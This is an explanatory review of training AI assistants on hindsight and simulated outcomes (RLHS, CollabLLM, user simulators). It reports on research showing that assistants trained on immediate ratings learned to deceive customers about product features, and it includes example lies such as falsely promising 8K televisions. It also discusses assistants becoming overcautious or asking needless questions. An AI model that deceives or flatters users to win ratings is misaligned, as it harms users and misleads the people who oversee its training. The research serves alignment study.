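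Most of these changes are downward, which fits the idea that people rate outputs too generously before using them. Over time, though, cold models became more engaging, daily users found their advisers more useful, and the small dip in mood that followed personal advice disappeared. The developers hardly changed their estimate. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate hindsight ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from every immediate rating.

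Reward models are trained on comparisons between outputs, so a drop in ratings matters for training only if it is larger for some outputs than for others. Ratings of AI research ideas fell over a point more than ratings of experts' ideas, and ratings of warm models fell relative to those of cold ones. A model trained on the early judgments would learn to favour the kind of output that later did worse.

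None of these studies isolates the effect of learning an outcome. To do that, a study would need to have people rate the same output twice, after the same delay, and let only a random half find out in between how it worked. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, with ratings before and after the outcome, comes closer than most. Programmers would be good subjects for a version with real work. They could rate a piece of AI-written code when they received it and again an hour later, after a random half had run it. The second ratings from the other half would show how much people change their answers simply because someone asks again.

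Such an experiment would need about 110 programmers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the fall in trust in BITE. This assumes that the change in a person's rating typically varies by about one point on a five-point scale.

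## How does training on simulated consequences work, and what did it achieve?

Developers who train on hindsight ratings from real users have to wait for each outcome, and they may have to let people be harmed to find out that some advice was bad. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) avoids both problems by simulating the outcomes. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A world model then predicts the outcome of that decision, and the rater sees the prediction before judging the assistant.

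In an early version for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Liang and colleagues attributed the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback", but in later versions they attributed it to what the rater learns. The later explanation is better because a simulated outcome can arrive seconds after the conversation, while a rater who waits a week without learning what happened still has to guess.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

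In the main example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. She can't see the specifications, so she has to rely on the chatbot's description. Her utility is 1 if she buys a television with 8K, −1 if she buys one without it and 0 if she buys nothing.

*Foresight value* is the utility she expects under her own beliefs after the conversation. *Hindsight value* is the utility expected under a world model that doesn't see the conversation. Liang and colleagues define both as averages over possible states of the world, such as "option A has 8K" and "option A doesn't have 8K":

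foresight value = sum over states of (her probability for the state) × (utility of what she does in that state)

hindsight value = sum over states of (the world model's probability for the state) × (utility of what she does in that state)

In both formulas, her actions depend on the conversation, as they should, because people ask for advice to make better decisions. The only difference is that one formula uses her probabilities, which the chatbot's words can change, while the other uses the world model's, which they can't.

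Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, she leaves the shop, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that option A has 8K and she is 90% convinced, she buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so lying scores higher than telling the truth. A bolder lie that leaves her 99% convinced scores 0.98, although the television is the same. A world model with access to the specifications gives both lies a hindsight value of −1.

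### Why the world model can make some mistakes

If the world model lacks the specifications and gives option A a 30% chance of having 8K, buying it has a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, when the correct value is −1. This estimate is too high, but the truthful reply still scores higher.

The chatbot also can't exploit this mistake by lying more boldly. If a language model simulates the outcomes, developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt. Once the customer has decided to buy, making her more confident doesn't change the score, whereas under foresight value every increase in her confidence raised it.

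Some errors can still do harm despite this independence. If the world model gave option A a 60% chance of having 8K, buying it would score 0.2 and leaving would score 0. Training would then favour whatever persuades customers to buy option A, including lies. The chatbot can't make the world model more optimistic, but it can learn to steer people towards choices that the world model already overrates. A simulator may also misrepresent how people would behave.

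The rater still sees the conversation, and Liang and colleagues note on their project page that an AI can raise its reward by influencing a rater's emotions as well as her beliefs. A simulated outcome corrects her belief that she has bought an 8K television, but it doesn't necessarily stop her from rating the chatbot higher because it was charming.

### From a conversation to a training signal

Liang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated online shop. Each scenario drew on ten products, with eight features and a price apiece, and customers chose among three options. The training data came from these steps:

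1. **Conversation.** The assistant, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, sees the product details. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who needs a particular feature but can't see which products have it. In some scenarios the customer can't see the prices either.
2. **Decision.** The simulated customer reasons in writing and then buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. **Outcome.** The customer learns whether the purchase has the feature.
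4. **Rating.** The customer compares this shop with a second one and picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The developers train the assistant on these choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on immediate feedback, which skips the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant model and used 10,000 of them for training. Producing this dataset took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one or two.

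They fine-tuned the assistants in two main ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons, and the assistant then keeps writing new replies and learning from their scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and learns from the recorded pairs alone. It gives each reply the score

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

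and adjusts the assistant until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. An assistant raises a reply's score by becoming more likely to write it than the original model was.

The training used no human ratings. A model rated the outputs instead, so the baseline that the paper calls RLHF is, strictly speaking, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Liang and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which the two methods gave similar results.

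The researchers also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B made the same choices as people. They picked ten scenarios from the training set and had 30 people visit both shops in each one, decide what to buy and say which shop they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but a true agreement rate as low as about 70% could also produce that result. Majority voting also hides disagreement, because a vote of 16 to 14 counts the same as a unanimous one. The description of this check has people choosing after the conversations and purchases and doesn't mention an outcome, so the check may be weak evidence of whether the model reacts to bad news as a person would.

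### Were the simulated outcomes true?

In January 2025, Liang and colleagues wrote that the system gives the customer "ground truth information about the outcome". In a later version of the paper, they wrote that a world model simulates the outcome instead. The main shop results are the same in both versions, so they probably come from customers who learned the true product facts. These results are good evidence about the value of correct outcomes, but weaker evidence about outcomes that a model has to guess.

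Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the benefit remains even if the assistant's own world model supplies the outcomes, because the world model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. This argument doesn't establish how accurate those outcomes would be. A model that can predict whether a television has 8K may be poor at predicting how much a family would enjoy a week in Sicily.

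Developers who use the assistant's own model this way should also use a frozen copy of it to simulate the outcomes. Otherwise, training could make the predicted outcomes more optimistic along with the replies, and the two would no longer be independent.

### Partial and oracle hindsight

With *partial hindsight*, the rater learns only some of the relevant facts, such as whether the television she bought has 8K, while *oracle hindsight* gives her all of them, including facts about the products she didn't buy. Partial hindsight is closer to ordinary life, since people rarely find out how their other options would have turned out.

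Partial hindsight also leaves the assistant some room to mislead. In one failure that Liang and colleagues published, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770, respectively. The product list didn't specify whether option C had them. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only option A was suitable. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, but paid $180 more than necessary.

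When customers cared about price, the utility of a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. This purchase scored 770 / 950 = 0.81. A customer with partial hindsight would see that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. With oracle hindsight, she would discover option B and might prefer the other shop.

### How far into the future does a rater need to see?

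A customer can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives, but the effects of career advice may take years to appear. A rater who looks back on the advice after a month has seen only the first part of the outcome. Liang and colleagues calculate how much her judgment could change if she saw the rest.

They divide the future into steps and give a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one received now. Suppose two assistants lead to different total utilities, and we estimate that difference from only the first N steps after the conversation. The lemma says that the estimate is wrong by at most

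γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. To prove this, add up what the rater hasn't seen. At each unseen step, the rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min, and the weights of those steps, γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + …, add up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

The theorem applies this to a rater who compares two outcomes. If R_A and R_B are their total utilities and c measures how consistently she picks the better one, a rater who could see the whole future would choose A with probability

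sigmoid(c × (R_A − R_B))

If she sees only N steps, the probability that she chooses A changes by no more than it would if we added the maximum error to R_A − R_B or subtracted it. For example, suppose γ is 0.9, rewards run from −1 to 1, c is 1 and outcome A is better by 1 in total. If she saw the whole future, she would choose A 73% of the time.

| Steps she sees (N) | Maximum error | How often she might choose A |
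|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.5% to 99.9% |
| 30 | 0.76 | 56% to 85% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing after ten steps, but after 50 it nearly determines her choice. These are worst cases, so ten steps will often be enough in practice. The bound also depends heavily on γ, which is close to 1 when the distant future matters almost as much as the present. If γ is 0.99, the maximum error after 50 steps is about 120, and reducing it to 0.09 takes over 750 steps.

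The theorem applies to a rater who sees what truly happened and whose probability of choosing an outcome depends only on the total utility of each outcome. It doesn't limit how wrong a simulator can be, so the case for simulated outcomes rests on their independence from the conversation. In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that people can accurately estimate all the rewards they have received so far. The cold-water and colonoscopy experiments give reason to doubt this, because people who look back on an experience don't simply add up its moments. Knowing the outcome can also bias a rater's judgment of the advice that led to it.

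In this analysis, ordinary RLHF is the case where N = 0, meaning that the rater sees no steps after the conversation. This leaves out the problem the method was meant to solve, which is that the chatbot can give the rater a false belief about what will happen, as it does when it falsely promises a customer an 8K television. The theorem shows that seeing more of the later steps brings a rater closer to the right answer, while the definitions of foresight and hindsight value explain why an immediate rating rewards lies.

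### What happened in the simulated shop

When the assistant trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily and its customers' utility fell. These are the final averages for Llama-2-7B, from Liang and colleagues, with the ratings converted from five stars to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
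| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO, oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 stars out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed, because only such purchases score below zero. On average, the customers would have done better to buy nothing.

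Partial hindsight raised the utility to 0.18 with both training methods. The maximum score is 1, but even a perfect assistant would average less than that, because in some scenarios no product had the required feature and the best outcome was for the customer to leave without buying, which scores 0. Oracle hindsight added another 0.05 or 0.06, a small gain given that the reported margins are about 0.03 either side of each average. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling customers about the product they had bought.

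Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO. One likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new replies and rewarding those that score well, so it can find ways of pleasing the customer that weren't in the original comparisons. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can make outputs worse. Here the customers' judgments were already wrong, so even a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would have encouraged lying.

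In two of the published conversations, the assistant trained on immediate feedback lied where the one trained with partial hindsight didn't. In the first, a customer wanted 8K resolution, but all three televisions had 4K. The immediate-feedback assistant said that two of them had 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two. The partial-hindsight assistant said that none of them did. In the second, the product list didn't specify whether the cheapest television could play 3D films. The immediate-feedback assistant said it could and recommended it. The partial-hindsight assistant said that this wasn't specified and recommended the cheapest television that could play them.

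An immediate rater had almost no chance of catching these lies, because the features were hidden from her and she had no product page, second shop assistant or review to check. Real shoppers can often check such sources, so these results probably overstate how badly immediate ratings would work in an ordinary shop. They are more relevant to medical or legal advice that the user can't easily check.

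### Would a fact-checker have done as well?

The customer's outcome depended on a fact that was already true during the conversation. A rater who could see the product list would have known the chatbot was lying, without waiting for a purchase or simulating one. The shop is therefore like the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which an answer was already right or wrong but the raters lacked the time to check it.

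In 2024, Lang and colleagues analysed how an AI can deceive raters who see only part of what it does. Liang and colleagues argue that this analysis, unlike theirs, leaves out what people do after the conversation, which is when bad advice hurts them. For example, if a chatbot lies about a television and the customer leaves without buying it, she has lost nothing, and a score based on outcomes takes this into account.

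But the main shop experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulating a purchase and how much from telling the rater the facts. The researchers could test this by adding a third group of assistants whose raters read the product list before judging the conversation. If those assistants served customers just as well, developers of shopping assistants could replace the simulation with fact-checking.

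Fact-checking can't fully assess an output when its consequences depend on the future or on the user. For example, three towns in a week may be too many for a user even if every ferry time in the itinerary is correct. Simulated outcomes would be most useful in such cases, because there is no list of answers to check against, but they would also be hardest to get right.

### Other kinds of advice, and tests of truthfulness

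Liang and colleagues' version published in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* reports results for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. RLHS served users substantially better than training on immediate feedback across these settings, so the shopping result is less likely to be a quirk of one set of prompts. Choosing a restaurant or course is also somewhat closer to planning a holiday than searching for a television with one feature is, because the choice has to suit the person making it.

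Liang and colleagues also tested whether training on one task changed how truthful the assistants were on other tasks. They used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer falsely. In this version, each question has one true and one false answer, and a model gets it right if it gives the true answer the higher probability. After training only on shopping conversations, the hindsight assistants did better than the original models, and the immediate-feedback assistants did worse.

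The published version adds HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, and TrustLLM, a broader set of trustworthiness tests. According to Liang and colleagues, RLHS consistently did better than the baselines on these benchmarks, and the harm from training on immediate feedback persisted outside the original task.

This is worrying for anyone who trains an assistant on quick ratings in a single product, because the assistant may become less truthful on unrelated subjects too. But the benchmarks don't test whether RLHS teaches an assistant to foresee consequences, since their multiple-choice questions don't involve a customer who acts on the answer and later regrets the outcome. The assistants may only have learned to state what they know and admit what they don't, which is still valuable.

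### Two hundred shoppers

Finally, Liang and colleagues had 200 people in the United States try two of the trained assistants. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. The researchers picked ten shopping scenarios at random from their test set and, for each scenario, randomly assigned ten people to each assistant.

Every participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask about this feature, ask about the price or say they were ready to decide. The assistant's replies were prepared in advance. After deciding whether to buy a product, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The median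 participant finished in just under five minutes.

| Average result | Immediate-feedback assistant | Hindsight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight assistant and might have chosen the other one. After buyers learned what they had bought, the rating of the immediate-feedback assistant fell by 1.09 points, or 27% of the scale. This drop was larger than any in the studies where people rated AI outputs before and after using them, but few of those people used an assistant that had learned to tell them what they wanted to hear.

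The study also helps separate the effect of learning an outcome from the effect of time, because only minutes passed between the two ratings. The fall in ratings does not seem to come from asking people the same question twice, because users of the hindsight assistant also answered twice and their average rating hardly changed.

If every suitable purchase scored exactly 1, a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads for utility gives about 47% of people buying an unsuitable product from the immediate-feedback assistant, compared with about 6% from the hindsight assistant. In scenarios where price also mattered, some suitable purchases scored less, so the true shares may be a few points higher.

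The differences in hindsight ratings, regret and utility all had p-values of .00005 or less. But the replies were prepared in advance, and the 100 people who used each assistant saw replies from only ten scenarios, so a single bad reply could disappoint everyone who read it. Treating each rating as independent therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as in the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues.

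Even so, counting scenarios instead of people gives fairly good evidence that the two assistants differed in honesty. The immediate-feedback assistant made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios and the hindsight assistant in none. If the two had been equally prone to making false claims, the same assistant would have been at fault in all eight scenarios only about once in 128 studies. Ten scenarios are too few, though, to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

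The participants learned the true product facts, not simulated outcomes, so the study shows that simulated hindsight produced a better assistant. It can't show whether human raters would give useful judgments after reading an outcome that a model had made up. A customer who learns that her television lacks 8K has little to dispute, but a person might dismiss an invented account of her holiday or take it too seriously.

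The researchers also gave each participant a requirement instead of letting them choose what they wanted, and judged the purchase by whether it met that requirement, sometimes along with the price. A real customer may ask for an 8K television and then discover that she can't see the difference from her sofa, or she may return one that has everything she asked for because it is ugly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people can value the same outcome differently and suggest personalising the simulation.

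Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight assistant, so more satisfied customers tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant correlation among people who used the immediate-feedback assistant. Ratings at the end of a chat were therefore informative when the assistant told the truth, but a developer who saw only the average ratings, 3.69 and 3.74, couldn't have known which assistant was truthful.

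## What can simulated consequences get wrong or leave out?

The easiest consequence to simulate is the rest of the conversation. A language model can play the user and write her next message, so developers don't need to predict things like ferries, the weather or how she will feel in a month. This helps in judging replies whose value depends on what the user says next, such as a question from the assistant.

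### The next turns of a conversation

Suppose a traveller asks how to get to Santa Maria without saying which of several towns she means. The assistant can guess or ask which one. A rater who sees only the next reply compares a complete answer with a question, and may prefer the answer even if it is about the wrong town. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why assistants so often guess.

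Their method rates a reply only after the conversation has continued. It starts with factual questions that different people had answered differently, and creates one simulated user for each answer. The assistant asks a clarifying question, a model writes each user's response, and the assistant answers each user. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer gets a score the same way and wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

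Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 questions. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a system finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer others.

| How the assistant learned to ask | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then from scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
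| Then from scores after the simulated turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the question alone helped two of the models little or not at all, while looking ahead helped all three. But the look-ahead method also had access to the right answers, which the reward model that scored the questions alone did not. Some of the gain may therefore come from that access, as it may have in the simulated shop.

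The simulated users also knew the answers, unlike most real people who ask factual questions. Someone who wants to know when a ferry line opened can't steer the assistant towards the right decade. The researchers discarded any reply from a simulated user that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. That might explain why asking the user a question also helped when only one answer was accepted. On those questions, Llama-2 scored 38.3 after asking and 25.4 when it answered directly.

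Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to writing, programming and mathematics. For each candidate reply, their method simulates three continuations of up to two turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averages their scores:

reward = average of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

Task success compares the result with a reference, such as a finished article or the solution to a problem. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1.

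In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but makes assumptions the user doesn't share, while another asks what she needs. A model that rated helpfulness from the replies alone preferred the first. After two simulated turns, the second scored much higher because its question had led to correct code.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using it also finished 10.4% faster than with the original Llama-3.1-8B, and 15.6% faster than with the same model prompted to ask questions. Training the model with simulated users therefore helped real ones, at least by the end of the session. Participants gave their ratings before anyone else had read what they wrote, so the study can't show whether the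 blog posts attracted readers.

Training also made CollabLLM ask for clarification more often when a question was already clear. On a separate test, it asked about 28% of unambiguous questions, up from 10% for the original model, and 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16%. One possible cause is that the simulated user was told to make vague or incomplete requests early on. An assistant trained only with such users may learn to ask for clarification even when it doesn't need to. The reward for interactivity may also have encouraged it to ask more questions.

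### Random and systematic errors

A simulator can make errors that are unrelated to the advice. Suppose a frank itinerary is better than a rosy one, and 80% of raters would choose it if they saw the true outcomes. If the simulator swaps the two outcomes in a random fifth of cases, 68% still choose the frank one (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The training signal is weaker, so training needs more comparisons, but it still pushes the model toward frank itineraries.

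Simulation errors do more damage when they always favour the same kind of advice, as do human raters' errors. If simulated travellers never get tired, a packed itinerary will turn out well in every simulation, and the assistant will learn to write packed itineraries.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found an error of this kind in sales conversations. The data were 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point, had it write the customer's next message, and used another model to classify the real and simulated messages.

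Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance to the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one example, a real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

Chen stresses that the simulator was much more accurate for buyers than for non-buyers. However, even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the groups, because its output is based only on the conversation so far, while a real customer's next message also reflects intentions she hasn't revealed. Its simulated messages would tend to sound too keen for customers who later leave and too reluctant for those who later buy.

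Combining the two groups avoids this problem, but the simulated customers still seem too interested in buying. By a rough calculation from Chen's figures, real customers resisted in 20% of their messages and considered buying in 28%, compared with 14% and 43% for simulated customers. The gap was widest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones considered buying. Chen didn't train an agent on these simulations, but an agent rewarded when simulated customers consider buying would probably learn to pitch too often.

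Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient almost removed the average error. The difference between buyers and non-buyers remained, and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. But a perfect simulator would also show a difference between the two groups, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes. It is unclear whether the instruction also corrected the simulator's reaction to pressure, because the figures for sales pitches come from the simulator without it. The study covers one service, and a model assigned all the labels, which were not checked against human labels.

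### How closely simulated users resemble people

Direct comparisons of simulated and real users were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported the broadest one since then in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent.

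| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Similarity to people (0–100) | 92.7 | at most 76.0 |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |

The similarity index combines behaviour, task results and ratings, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier by giving information early and responding calmly when the agent made mistakes.

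Simulated users were also poor substitutes for human raters. GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Comparing replies wouldn't cancel this out, because GPT-5.1 inflated scores for some qualities much more than others, and that could change which reply wins.

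Newer models won't necessarily fix this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, better chatbots were not reliably better simulators. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt based on their findings, which made some behaviour more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6. Their human participants were also playing assigned roles, and someone pretending to return a broken lamp may be more patient than someone really returning one.

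*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. The two views are partly compatible, because a simulator that overrates every assistant by 10 points still ranks them correctly. Training requires a more accurate simulator, because the assistant keeps adapting to the simulator and can learn the behaviour it overrates.

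Researchers are also automating checks on simulators. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to score how faithfully a simulated conversation reproduces a real user's behaviour. When the scores for two simulations differed by one point, the higher-scoring one matched the researchers' own choice 80.5% of the time, and 97.4% of the time when the gap was three points or more. This check covers only how the simulated user behaves in conversation, and doesn't test whether a simulated holiday resembles a real one.

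### Roads not taken

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before they rated the service again. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K resolution, and a customer who wants one leaves without buying. She gets a utility of 0 when she could have had 1, but she has no reason to complain. This kind of hindsight exposes false promises more readily than false discouragement, so training on it could make an assistant too cautious.

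If one of two replies leads the customer to the right television, a rater who compares them can see what she missed with the other reply. But if both replies discourage her from buying it, the rater won't see that she missed anything.

A simulator could show people the outcome of a choice they didn't make. If a traveller stayed at home because the assistant warned of a ferry strike, it could describe both her week at home and the trip she would have had. She can't make that comparison in real life because she never took the trip, but for the same reason nobody can check whether the simulated trip is accurate.

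### Slow effects and effects on other people

Some effects are too small to notice after one reply. Suppose an assistant writes all of someone's emails in Italian, and each email reduces her remaining ability to write them herself by 0.1%. A rater who sees the consequences of a single email will see a good email and no loss. After 1,000 emails, the user has 37% of her original ability left. To catch this, a simulation would have to follow her habit over years, and someone would have to know how fast the skill fades.

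Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes. They suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold, but leave this to future work.

Their definition of utility also adds up only the user's own rewards, so harm to other people counts only as far as the user cares about it. In Chen's conversations the parent was the customer, so the parent's rating could leave out the interests of the son or daughter whose partner was at stake.

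Simulating one user at a time also leaves out what happens when many people get the same advice. For example, an assistant might recommend a little-known beach that is empty in the simulation but crowded in reality because 10,000 travellers got the same tip.

### Rare but severe outcomes

Suppose an assistant advises a traveller to skip travel insurance. This saves her $100 but leaves her with a 1% risk of a $50,000 hospital bill, so she loses $400 on average. If each rater sees ten simulated trips, about 90% of raters (0.99^10) would see only the saving and prefer this advice. With three simulated futures, as in CollabLLM, the share would be 97%.

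Adding raters doesn't solve this, because each rater gets one vote, whether they see the hospital bill or a saving of $100. About one in ten sees the bill, so if each rater compares the advice with a recommendation to buy insurance, about 90% will wrongly prefer the advice. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the advice about 2.2 points higher.

Averaging the amounts would give the right answer, because the few large losses would outweigh the many small savings. CollabLLM averages numerical scores across its simulated futures, but when it uses DPO, it turns the averages into pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which discards how far apart the averages were.

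A rater would need to view about 300 simulated trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the hospital bill at least once. A better method would be to have the simulator list serious outcomes with their probabilities and show raters that list. People may be bad at weighing a 1% risk, but raters would at least know about it. If the simulator doesn't include the risk at all, neither this method nor more samples will reveal it.

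### Does the simulator stay independent of the advice?

Liang and colleagues tolerate errors in their world model because it isn't given the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the predicted outcomes by exaggerating. In the shop, the trained assistant achieved an average utility of 0.12 when its own model simulated the outcomes and 0.18 when a larger model did.

The argument covers deception but not honest mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a ferry runs on Tuesdays. It writes an itinerary that relies on the ferry, and when asked to simulate the trip, it describes a pleasant Tuesday crossing. The simulation repeats the error, even though the simulator never saw the itinerary's wording, because the same model produced both. Training would then reward the mistake. A different model might not make the same mistake, but models trained on similar text may share many errors,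 so checking a current timetable would be safer.

Independence is also harder to maintain when the advice is more complicated than which television to buy. To predict what a person will do, a simulator needs to be given what she was told. When the choice is between televisions, the model simulating the customer can be given the conversation, and the world model needs only a short label for her decision, such as "bought option A".

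An itinerary is harder to reduce to a label. If it sends her to "a quiet beach with clear water", the simulator's input must identify the beach and may also include the description. A language model continuing from that text may well simulate a beach that matches it. A more attractive description would then produce a better simulated trip, so exaggeration would again be rewarded.

Developers could strip the advice down to places, dates and bookings before passing it to the world model. They could also test for leaks by writing two itineraries with identical plans, one in plain language and one full of praise, and simulating both many times. If the simulated user has a better time with the second, the simulator isn't independent of the advice's wording. A user might enjoy a trip more because she was looking forward to it, but that effect belongs in the model of the user and shouldn't change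 external conditions, such as how crowded the beach is.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues can hide the reply from their simulators, because the simulated user has to respond to it. The reference answer protects their methods, because the assistant can't change it by being persuasive. CollabLLM's interactivity score lacks this protection, since the judge reads the conversation itself.

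### Showing raters what happened to earlier users

Developers could show raters what happened to people who received similar advice before, instead of simulating what might happen. A rater comparing two itineraries might learn that 1,200 earlier travellers took the three-town route and that a third of them cancelled the last hotel. These records existed before the assistant wrote its reply, so the reply's wording can't influence them. They would also include outcomes that nobody thought to simulate.

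Records also help reveal rare harm, if raters see totals. Among 10,000 travellers, a 1% risk would harm about 100. If each rater saw only ten randomly chosen cases, about 90% of raters would again see no harm.

But the people in the records chose what to do. Travellers who followed a packed itinerary may have been unusually energetic, so their good reviews don't show how others would cope. Random assignment would solve this, as it did in several of the studies of AI use, but a company's ordinary records rarely come from random assignment. Records also contain nothing about advice that no one has given before, and they show a harm only after earlier users have suffered it.

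Companies also record what is easy or useful for them to record. The matchmaking service knew who had paid, but payment doesn't show whose child had found a partner. Even a clear record can conflict with people's own judgment. In the customer-service study, an automatic check compared the final database with the expected one. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check may have been too strict, or the participants may have overlooked errors.

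Real records may be most useful for testing a simulator. Developers could hide the results of some past trips, have the simulator predict them, and compare its errors for different kinds of advice. Comparisons between packed and relaxed itineraries could still be sound if the simulator overrated both equally. But if it overrated only the packed ones, developers would know that an assistant trained on it was likely to recommend packed itineraries too often.

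## Does knowing the outcome make a judgment fairer?

An assistant advises a traveller to take the evening ferry the day before her flight home. The ferry runs on 95% of evenings, but that evening its engine fails and she misses her flight. She is then asked in a survey to rate the advice.

Her rating can go wrong in two ways. She may decide that anyone could have seen the breakdown coming, and that the chance of missing the flight was more like 30%. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Or she may accept that the chance was 5% and still call the advice bad because she missed her flight. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision.

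### How predictable the past looks

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

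Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the students who had read an ending thought it more likely than the students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students estimated the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among students who didn't know the ending. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after early defeats.

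Learning how a war ended can justify revising your estimate of the odds, so Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the ending, and those guesses were 8.7 points too high.

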